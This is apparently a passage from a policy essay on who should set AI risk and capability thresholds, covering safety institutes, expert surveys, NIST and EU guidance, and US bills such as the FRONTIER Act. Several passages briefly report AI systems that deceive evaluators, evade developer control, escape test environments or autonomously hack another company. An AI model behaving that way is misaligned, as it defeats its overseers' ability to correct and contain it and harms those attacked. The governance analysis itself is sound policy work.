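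The International Network of AI Safety Institutes came closest to addressing thresholds at its launch. Its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) lists six qualities of a good assessment, the first of which is that people can act on it. The members suggested that one way to achieve this is to estimate a model's risk against "tolerance levels or thresholds". The "risk tolerance" would be defined in advance, so that a given level of risk leads to a given set of safeguards, and example scenarios could illustrate where the limit lies.

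The members didn't specify who that would be, and each remained free to weigh risks against benefits in its own way. They also wanted a wide range of people, including those the risks might directly affect, to help carry out the assessments and interpret the results. This is a sensible basis for advice on thresholds, but it doesn't include a threshold or a plan to write one.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Two months later, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight areas on which the members agreed. They concern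 how to conduct tests, for example by stating the purpose beforehand, making the work repeatable and reporting uncertainty.

The members had not agreed on whether evaluations should use risk models. Some outside evaluators use them to link a test to a specific way harm could occur, but participants in the discussions pointed out that many evaluations aren't meant to measure risk. General benchmarks are an example. For thresholds, though, a risk model connects a limit on harm to a limit on capability. Without one, an institute can give a minister an AI model's score on a set of hacking tasks but can't estimate how much damage the score implies.

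The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models developed by others. It covers tests that a computer can mark, and much of it would help anyone comparing a model with a capability threshold.

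Testers often adjust their prompts to get the best performance out of a model. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high. The guidance therefore suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the other 20–30% unseen until the end. It also advises testers to record whether the developer's safeguards were on, to check whether the model cheated or noticed it was being tested, and to consider worst-case results when assessing risk.

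The network's guidance doesn't mention risk thresholds, and it explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. It also leaves out studies of how much a model helps people with a task, attempts to get round safeguards, and most of what is special to testing AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. Those tests matter most for biological weapons, misuse and loss of control. The network may cover them later, and it plans to focus particularly on agents next. It is reasonable to start with the easiest kind of test, but the guidance so far offers little to a government that wants advice on thresholds.

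The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper by the French institute, INESIA, on what to test when money and time are short. INESIA recommends that evaluators first establish which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and what results would change the next step. Such a result is effectively a threshold, so an institute that followed this advice would have to ask the decision-maker for one before it began testing.

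### Whom experts want to set thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, by Schuett, Choi and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on who should advise and who should decide. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it in August 2025. In September and October 2024, the researchers invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of those 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished. Academia, government, business and civil society each supplied between a fifth and about a quarter of the respondents, and nearly a third lived in the United States.

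Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They also agreed that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). About 127 people answered the question about who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
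|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts therefore rejected something close to the current arrangement, in which companies mostly set their own thresholds. They also showed less support than one might expect for the obvious alternative, governments setting thresholds alone. On average, they were almost exactly neutral about governments and companies setting thresholds together, which could include governments setting the outer bounds and companies filling in the detail.

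Respondents wanted input from academic and research institutions (1.43), civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04), but were less enthusiastic about input from the general public (0.66). The list didn't include national institutes, which appear in the survey mainly as an example of an independent public body that companies should notify when a model crosses a threshold. Respondents supported notification for capability thresholds (1.16) and more strongly for "red lines" (1.35), which the survey defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Private-sector respondents supported notification for capability thresholds less than others did (0.5 against 1.33).

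The survey therefore gives only indirect support for using the institutes as advisers. An institute could serve on the sort of panel that respondents favoured, or supply it with evidence. But respondents, who were not asked about this, might equally have thought of an institute as part of "government" and wanted to dilute its influence.

Respondents' answers about what a risk threshold should do fit an advisory role better. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22), but were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether crossing one should automatically rule out release, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They also worried that companies would play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44), which is an argument for getting the estimate from someone other than the developer.

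Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, with good reason. The survey questions assumed that thresholds are worth having, so the results can't show how many experts would rather do without them. Schuett had also co-written one of the main papers in favour of risk thresholds. Respondents answered in 2024, before the Paris and Delhi summits showed how little governments would do about thresholds.

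A public consultation with open questions ran on the OECD's website alongside the survey. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey, so it was not a representative sample of the public. Twelve participants stressed the importance of expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. Some of the experts warned that people without technical knowledge might struggle to contribute much.

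### The workshop in Paris

UK AISI and the OECD's AI unit held a workshop on the same questions at the Paris summit. They invited people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU AI Office, SaferAI and Humane Intelligence (an organisation that audits AI systems), and from the nuclear and aviation industries. The organisers' summary, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, reports that some participants doubted whether the older industries' methods would transfer to AI. They argued that frontier models are new and keep changing, that there is little data on past accidents, and that people can use one model for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

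The comparison with early nuclear power is partly persuasive. A regulator that must wait for a long record of accidents before setting a limit will set it too late to prevent the accidents that matter. But a reactor has one main purpose and a limited number of ways to fail, so the comparison doesn't address AI's generality, which may matter more than its novelty.

Participants accepted that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which involves value judgements. They added that a number can hide these judgements, because a probability looks like the output of a calculation. They also warned against groupthink. Developers' frameworks mostly cover the same few dangers (weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own), and people with other expertise might prioritise other risks.

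The workshop ended with open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold, how to involve people from outside AI, and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. UK AISI acted as a convener, which is a useful part of an adviser's job. The organisers did not propose a threshold, and much of the expertise at the workshop came from companies that would be subject to one.

### Proposals for thresholds

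In February 2025, the month of the Paris AI summit, Deepika Raman and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which offers developers and governments a template for setting thresholds. The method starts from intolerable outcomes and works back. Analysts compare a model's possible effects with a suitable base case to judge whether the increase in risk is minimal or substantial. They then estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, identify the combinations that nobody should accept, and add a margin of safety because the estimates will be poor. Where numbers are unavailable, they use qualitative judgements. People from different sectors deliberate over the final thresholds.

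The Berkeley group wanted thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and preferred to err on the side of safety while data are scarce. It says it draws no explicit red lines and leaves developers and regulators to apply the template. Its three case studies cover weapons of mass destruction, models that deceive their evaluators, and misinformation.

The first version of the recommendations, in November 2024, defined intolerable risks by the dangerous capabilities that someone might misuse. After an online workshop and written comments on that version, the group extended the scope to harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* explains that a focus on misuse alone would let the industry avoid responsibility for slower damage. The argument is fair, but the wider scope takes the thresholds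 further from what an institute can test. Testers can find out whether a model helps a novice with a step towards a weapon, but they can't run a trial to see whether it will weaken democratic norms over ten years.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Western and Chinese scientists, proposed concrete wording for five red lines in March 2024. In the version that Schuett and colleagues reproduce, one red line rules out systems that can copy or upgrade themselves unless people expressly approve and help, and another rules out systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". An institute could test for the first with little further instruction once someone had defined what counts as help, but testing for the second requires someone to decide how large a financial loss counts as serious.

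The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, gave the institutes a more definite place. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* made four recommendations to the governments meeting in Paris:

- agree that the world needs common international thresholds
- adopt interim thresholds at once and improve them over time
- settle on shared definitions of terms such as "frontier AI" and "control"
- create national regulators, by the end of 2025, to put the international rules into practice

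The interim thresholds would combine a limit on training computation with a few warning signs, such as a model's ability to help synthesise biological agents, copy itself, or rewrite and improve its own code. CFG calls these qualitative risk thresholds, but they are capability and compute thresholds, since none is defined by the likelihood or severity of harm. CFG defends setting them by expert consensus because radiology and food safety did the same when experimental data were scarce.

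In this scheme the institutes supply technical expertise and share information with one another and with companies. Governments agree on the thresholds, and national regulators enforce them. CFG adds that the institutes' network might one day grow into a formal international body that looks after the thresholds. The network has since moved towards measurement, and the American government has rejected global rules, so such a body looks less likely than it did in early 2025. The division of labour doesn't depend on an international body, because a single country could ask its institute for interim thresholds and have a regulator or minister adopt them.

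### What the advice might contain

If a government asks its institute about a new model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, the institute can, at a minimum, report the result, its uncertainty and the test conditions. The network's guidance covers this kind of report for simpler tests. An institute that only reports the result does not advise ministers on whether 60% is too high.

At the other extreme, the institute could recommend a limit, for example that no company should release a model that scores above 50%. This is easy to act on, but it combines an estimate of how much damage such a model could do with an opinion about how much damage is acceptable, and the minister can't tell how much each influenced the limit.

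An institute could make a conditional recommendation, in which it works out the capability threshold implied by each of several possible limits on harm and leaves the choice of limit to a minister. In the earlier illustration of a biological attack in five stages, limiting the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people to 1 in 10,000 a year allowed novices to pass each stage about 14% of the time, while a limit of 1 in 10 billion allowed about 0.9%. The institute could give the minister both results, with the assumptions behind them.

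This seems the best form of advice, because the institute supplies the expertise and the minister, who has the mandate, makes the choice. It is also the most demanding, because the institute needs a risk model it is prepared to defend, and the network had not agreed on whether evaluators should use risk models at all. If the institute got the link between the stages wrong, the minister could pick a strict limit and end up with a lax one. The institute would have to show how much its answer changes under different assumptions, and that range could be wide.

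### If nobody has to listen

Companies and governments can ignore an institute's advice. The Seoul commitments invited companies to take input from their home governments, but Stelling and colleagues later found almost no sign of outside guidance in the companies' thresholds. Governments are no more reliable, since the ministers' plan to identify thresholds did not require anyone to explain a missed deadline, and a government can set aside inconvenient findings from its own institute.

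The usual reply is that ministers should be free to reject the institute's advice, because choosing between a limit of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 10 billion is a value judgement, and nobody elected the institute's staff. If a minister rejects the advice and people die as a result, parliament can demand an explanation and voters can remove the government, whereas the minister could blame the institute if it had set the limit.

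This is a good defence of advising ministers who have the power to set a limit, but a poor defence of advising developers, who mostly set the thresholds today. When a developer ignores an institute, the value judgement stays with a company that profits from the release and answers mainly to its investors. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed objected to that arrangement more than to any other. An advisory institute therefore does little to keep value judgements with accountable decision-makers unless a legislature or regulator first takes the decision away from developers.

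A minister can avoid accountability by never asking the institute for a recommendation, because nobody can criticise a choice that was never made in public. This is roughly what happened to the Seoul plan. A government could guard against it by requiring the institute to publish its conditional recommendations on a fixed schedule, and requiring the minister to respond publicly with a chosen limit and reasons. The minister could still reject every recommendation.

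Some of the evidence would have to stay secret. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but still wants evaluators to withhold sensitive test data on weapons and cyberattacks, and details of how to bypass safeguards. An institute could publish the possible limits and the capability threshold each implies while keeping the test questions secret. Outsiders could then debate the choice of limit, though they would have to accept some of the measurements without checking them.

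A minister may also defer too much to the institute. Few ministers can check a risk model, and a busy one will probably accept whatever the institute appears to favour. The institute would then set the threshold in practice, while the minister remained responsible for it. How the institute frames its options matters because most people offered three limits will choose the middle one. Panels of the kind the surveyed experts preferred could help by deciding, before the institute starts work, which limits it should analyse.

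## Institutes as drafters of thresholds and standards

A drafting institute writes the standard or threshold that developers have to meet, rather than recommending one to another body. A legislature, regulator or minister may still have to adopt the draft, but few politicians will rewrite a technical annex, so a drafter usually has more influence than an adviser.

An institute might draft at least three things that are called a "threshold" or "standard". In the earlier example of a five-stage biological attack, it could write the risk threshold (1 in 10,000 a year), the capability threshold used to apply it (a pass rate of about 14% per stage), or a test method. The test method would state the number of volunteers needed, their skill level, the time they get and what counts as a pass.

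An institute that writes a risk threshold makes the main value judgement, which is how much risk to accept. If it writes only a capability threshold, it is mostly translating a risk limit that someone else has chosen into a level of capability. If nobody has chosen a limit, the institute does so implicitly. Writing test methods leaves less room for value judgements.

Much of what standards bodies publish describes procedures and does none of these jobs. They may recommend, for example, that a company write down its thresholds and name the person who applies them.

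### What the proposals would have an institute write

In 2024, Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommended that a central body, such as the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, NIST, or the Frontier Model Forum, should eventually develop "standardized operationalizations" of risk thresholds. Operationalising a risk threshold means turning it into something people can check, so the proposal mainly concerns capability thresholds and tests. They also wanted separate thresholds for biological and cyber misuse, whereas Anthropic's policy at the time had one for misuse in general. A common standard would prevent companies that announce the same limit from checking it in ways that allow very different amounts of harm.

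Of the three candidates, the department answers to an elected minister, NIST is a standards agency, and the Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers. The choice between them matters little if the drafter only translates a limit that someone else has chosen. But Anderson-Samways and colleagues also expected a government or industry body to standardise the limit itself, and an industry body would then decide how much risk its own members may impose on the public.

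Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined a bigger role for NIST on 7 October 2026. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) would have NIST write "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards" for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure test environments. NIST would also write specialised standards for open-source models and update all the standards regularly. Under the proposal, developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards.

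Cantwell's outline doesn't mention a risk threshold. She probably has capability thresholds in mind, with safeguards attached to each, because "risk-based" usually means that safeguards increase with the danger, and she wants heightened review for models with dangerous capabilities. An auditor would need numbers or at least testable descriptions. The outline leaves open who would tell NIST how much risk those numbers should allow. If Congress passed a law that referred only to "catastrophic" harm, NIST's staff would have to decide how many deaths that means and how unlikely they must be.

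Agencies can take years to define such terms. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, critics of another federal framework, built around evaluations by CAISI, object that it relies on "severe risk" without defining it. They point out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable "critical" incident was still not settled.

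In February 2026, Cantwell and three other senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would authorise CAISI to develop guidance, standards and performance benchmarks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. She called these standards "voluntary" in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. By October, after OpenAI's agents had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, she wanted enforceable standards.

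Her framework is not yet a bill, but its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with a Senate majority of 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). MeriTalk noted before the election that Cantwell could return as committee chair if her party won. Most Senate bills still need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he dismissed AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

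*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, and publish it within six months. The scale would be modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A biosafety level prescribes containment for a given kind of pathogen without stating how often an escape would be acceptable. The AI scale would therefore be a set of capability thresholds, with the risk threshold behind them left unstated.

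Other proposals would give government drafters less to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would let developers keep writing their own safety frameworks but hold each one to minimum federal standards (ARI, 2026). *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026), an opinion article in Colorado Politics, proposes that Congress set lasting principles and NIST develop the testing methods and measurement tools, on the grounds that Congress can't write technical requirements fast enough. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House announced in September, would ask NIST for guidelines on tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. As WLRN describes them, these guidelines would set procedures but no limit on harm.

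### Drafting across borders

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the most detailed case for the institutes as drafters of international standards. Kristina Fort argues that they combine technical expertise with the standing of a government body, already work with one another, and can bring a country's developers and researchers together. She judges possible drafters by their responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Responsiveness is how quickly a group can write and revise standards. Legitimacy depends on broad participation, endorsement by the relevant countries and protection from capture by industry. A group needs expertise to write standards specific enough for someone to check compliance.

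| Who drafts | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Fort's example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

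Fort wants the Seoul signatories to set "safety thresholds" but doesn't say whether these are limits on risk or on capability. Risk seems to be at least part of it, since she thinks this group is best for standards that reflect the "risk appetite and values" of like-minded countries. A small group could also revise its thresholds regularly. The signatories could later submit their work to the ISO and IEC committee. Other countries might copy it before then, which Fort calls "the AISI effect".

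China comes in for standards that build trust. Both governments gain if each knows how the other will respond to an accident, and they don't need the same view of acceptable danger to agree on that. Fort expects the talks to take place behind closed doors and to leave out most other countries, so she gives this group only a medium score for legitimacy. (Cantwell's framework contains a similar idea, a secure line to China modelled on the Soviet-era red phone.)

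The ISO and IEC committee has the broadest membership, with 39 participating countries as of August 2024. By then it had published 31 AI standards and was developing 35 more. It normally revises a standard every five years. Each country is represented by one body, usually a general standards organisation with little knowledge of AI, so an institute could take part only by advising its national delegation or having one of its experts nominated to a working group.

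It is strange to assign the most value-laden standard to the group with the lowest legitimacy. The choice is partly explained by how Fort measures legitimacy, which is by how many countries and interests take part. A threshold that eleven governments adopt for their own developers needs those governments' consent more than the rest of the world's. But this argument is weaker when a model released in California could help someone attack a city in a country that had no part in the decision.

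Shared values may also help less than Fort hopes. Anderson-Samways and colleagues found limits for accidents with many deaths that differed by as much as a factor of a million, and the loosest and strictest came from two European democracies, Britain and the Czech Republic. If countries with so much in common can differ that widely, the signatories would still face a hard negotiation over the number, even if they agreed on everything else.

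Fort acknowledges that most institutes, especially UK AISI, would need wider mandates, more staff and more experience with standards work. The institutes' network has since focused on test methods and seems no closer to producing thresholds.

### Who fills in the number now

The existing official texts on AI risk mostly answer this question in the same way. The developer fills in the number.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. This voluntary guide has four parts (govern, map, measure and manage) and covers every kind of AI, from hiring software to chatbots. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST advises organisations to determine and document their own, but also to stop developing or using a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*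 reports that a bipartisan House task force concluded the framework sets only a theoretical baseline and "is not a standards document".

NIST's guidance on misuse (AI 800-1), which began as the July 2024 draft mentioned earlier, applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The second public draft, of January 2025, has separate appendices that apply the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks, and another on the characteristics of good measurements. This is much closer to a test method than the general framework is, but the developer still decides how much misuse risk is too much.

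CAISI helped to write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026. (By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The document sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. It advises developers to assess the risk before each training run or evaluation and go ahead only if their leadership is satisfied with it, according to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. After an incident, they should record how much risk they accepted when they restarted. A company could follow all of this advice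 with almost any risk limit its executives were comfortable with.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Under Measure 4.1 of the code's safety and security chapter, a developer describes how it will decide whether the systemic risks from its model are acceptable. For each risk, it normally defines a series of tiers, which must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. The definition of a tier can also include estimates of risk. The developer can use another criterion where tiers don't suit the risk, except for the four risks that the code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

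The developer must also explain, in the safety framework it gives to the EU AI Office, how using its criteria keeps each risk, and all the risks together, acceptable. In the terms used here, the code requires capability thresholds, makes risk thresholds optional, and leaves the developer to write both.

An American developer needs to satisfy only itself, while a developer that has signed the European code has to give the reasons for its risk tiers to the AI Office, which can question them and has enforcement powers under the AI Act. The AI Office can hardly judge those reasons without its own view of how much risk is too much. If it accepts one company's tiers and rejects another's, its decisions will create a de facto limit, which outsiders may have trouble working out.

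An institute could make that limit visible by publishing a default capability threshold. Developers would adopt it or explain publicly why they had chosen another, as companies listed in London must do with their corporate governance code. This would leave developers of unusual models some freedom and give critics a specific threshold to dispute. Someone with the authority to choose a risk threshold would still have to give one to the institute. Otherwise, the institute would be making that value judgement itself when it set the default.

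### Voluntary texts that harden

Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, considers NIST's involvement one of the framework's good parts. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he likes that NIST's standards are usually voluntary and flexible, and that NIST develops them with industry. He also wants any federal framework to override state laws, because he thinks a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

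The same reasons count against relying on NIST in the way Cantwell proposes. Her standards would be enforceable, and an auditor would have to confirm compliance before a release. Companies can be open with NIST at little risk while its texts carry no penalties. If a NIST threshold could delay a product, they would have a reason to contest it and to be careful about what they tell NIST. If federal law also overrode state law, NIST's limit would apply to every American developer, and no state could set a stricter one. In September 2026, ARI and other groups asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed, which would make a lax NIST threshold less harmful.

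Voluntary practices can acquire legal weight without anyone making them compulsory. National Law Review expects the October practices to become the benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, although they are expressly voluntary and not legal guidance. The new official definition of a control incident could appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and requests for evidence in lawsuits. A developer that ignored the practices and then caused harm would have to explain to a judge why it had ignored them. Officials would by then have written part of the law on AI accidents without a vote by legislators.

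The legal effect of voluntary guidance depends on what it specifies, however. The October practices let a company's leadership set the limit, so a court that relied on them could ask whether executives had assessed the risk and recorded their decision, but would have no figure to compare that decision with. If the same drafters published a voluntary capability threshold, a developer whose model exceeded it would be in legal trouble after an accident, even if it had good technical reasons to think the threshold too strict.

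Some texts become binding through a legislative vote. The House bill that FedScoop describes would require federal agencies to use NIST's risk framework. Legislators can also require their own approval for later changes. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The energy secretary could suggest a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The case for a vote is stronger for a threshold that sets how much danger the law allows than for a compute threshold like this one.

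A single vote by Congress may not be enough if the statute requires developers to meet NIST's standard as NIST updates it, because NIST can change the content after the vote. Cantwell's regular updates seem to imply this kind of requirement. Legislators know what they are approving if the statute instead refers to the standard as it stood on a certain date.

Unelected officials could still make rules if the institutes were kept out of drafting. ARI claims that the Trump administration is already regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, warns that a federal process for reviewing models before release, which the White House intends to keep secret, could become permanent without any public input. She points to export controls as a better precedent. For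 decades the government published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which its rules applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. An institute could likewise keep its assessment methods classified but publish draft capability thresholds, so that outsiders could object to them.

### Industry at the drafting table

Standards bodies depend on companies for expertise and staff time, and most decide by consensus. Fort worries that national delegations to the ISO and IEC committee, lacking expertise of their own, will end up representing their domestic industry's views. She proposes making the institutes the delegations' main advisers on AI, so that delegations could get technical help from someone other than a developer.

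Companies take part openly in NIST's work. More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere attended its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). A smaller group, Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium, gave feedback on the October practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. These organisations know the most about how such agents fail, but strict advice would also burden them the most.

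Industry also influences legislatures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI have failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have become law. Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and only for certain causes. A government drafter might have chosen a different casualty threshold. The bill would also put a severity into law without a probability, an omission that Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' frameworks.

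ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that the deepest expertise is inside the companies and should inform federal rules, but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them. How far to apply this argument depends on what is being drafted. Developers can contribute a lot to a test method, and other experts can often catch a biased one by running it. Developers also have useful evidence for a capability threshold, but they have an interest in the assumptions behind it. Knowing how to train a model gives them no special authority on the risk threshold, where their financial interest is strongest.

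An institute can resist industry only if it has enough people to check what companies tell it. CAISI has an annual allocation of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In March of that year it could still produce a careful survey of how AI systems are monitored after release, drawing on three workshops and a literature review (NIST, 2026). Writing enforceable limits for four or five kinds of catastrophe, and defending each against a developer's own specialists, would take far more resources. If Congress assigned that work without funding it, NIST would probably have to rely on the companies for most of the analysis.

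### Numbers that go out of date

Even a well-chosen threshold may not suit models built three years later. For this reason, King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, opposes writing detailed technical standards into law. He praises a House bill that would instead license private organisations to judge whether each developer's framework is adequate. Those organisations would then have to decide what "adequate" means, and they may not all choose the same threshold.

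IAPS (2024) advised NIST to base its evaluation guidelines on desired outcomes rather than specific technical methods, which change faster. NIST also expects to keep revising its guidance. It expects new technical solutions to change the details of the October practices, and the road map that MeriTalk describes includes an update to NIST's main guidance on incident response and a standing group of outsiders to suggest further changes.

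Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and test methods also become outdated at different speeds. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on attacks that kill 1,000 people should change only if people change their minds about how much danger they will accept or what AI is worth to them, not because a better model appears. The capability threshold depends on facts about the world, which can change. In the five-stage example, if attempted attacks became twice as common, the permitted chance of success per attempt would halve, and the pass rate allowed at each stage would fall from about 14% to about 12%. Doubling the number of developers would have the same effect. Test methods can fail within months, once the questions have appeared in training data or models have become so good that every score is near the maximum.

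A legislature could set the risk threshold and have an institute recalculate the capability thresholds every year and change the tests whenever they stop working. The value judgement about acceptable risk would then go through the slow legislative process, while the institute could quickly update the parts that depend on evidence. This requires a risk model good enough to derive capability thresholds from the risk threshold, which nobody yet has for most of the harms in question. An institute under pressure could also relax a capability threshold without changing the legal limit, by assuming fewer attackers or better safeguards. To guard against this, the institute would have to publish its assumptions with each revision. The legislature could also let it tighten a threshold on its own authority but require a vote before it loosened one.

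## Institutes as certifiers of models and auditors

A national AI safety institute could certify AI models one at a time, so that a developer needs its approval before a release, or it could license private auditors to judge the models. Either role would give the institute more power than advising ministers or drafting standards. Ministers can ignore advice and companies can dispute what a standard means, but a developer that is refused a certificate has to change its model or keep it off the market.

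A pass/fail decision sets a threshold even if nobody writes down a number. Suppose an official body reviews four models without any stated limit. Outsiders later estimate how much each adds to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The two models that passed add 1 in 2 million and 1 in 50,000, and the two that failed add 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 300. The body has acted as if its limit were between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 8,000. If it had failed the 1 in 50,000 model and passed the 1 in 8,000 model, no single limit would explain its decisions, and the developer of the safer model could fairly complain.

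Tests can't confirm very small probabilities of harm, so in practice a certifying institute would look at capability scores and safeguards. Its decisions would still imply a limit on harm, but the institute might not know what that limit was. Licensing an auditor also sets a limit, though indirectly, because an official who approves an auditor's methods also accepts the most dangerous model those methods would let through.

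A certifier has to give a yes or a no, even when its judgment is only "probably fine." It can't follow Jeffrey's recommendation to report a probability and leave the decision to someone else.

### What Congress would decide in the FRONTIER Act

The most developed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill divides the decision about acceptable risk among Congress, the developers, private auditors, a new Commerce Department official and the commerce secretary.

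Congress would decide how severe a harm has to be to count as catastrophic. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

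Under these conditions, a model that helped a thousand criminals kill one person each would not count, because no single incident would reach the limit. Falls in share prices don't count as property damage, and lawful activity by the federal government is exempt.

The definition requires the risk to be "material", but the bill doesn't define the word or give a figure for likelihood. A 1 in 100 chance of 51 deaths is presumably material, but lawyers could argue either way about a 1 in 10 million chance.

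Congress would also decide which companies the law covers. The bill has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it does |
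| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these coverage thresholds but not lower them. This is odd, because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set them at the level that best captures the developers whose work poses catastrophic risk. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, in three years a company could match one of today's 10<sup>26</sup> models with an eighth of the computation. The law would not cover the new model, though it would be just as dangerous, and only Congress could lower the threshold to include it.

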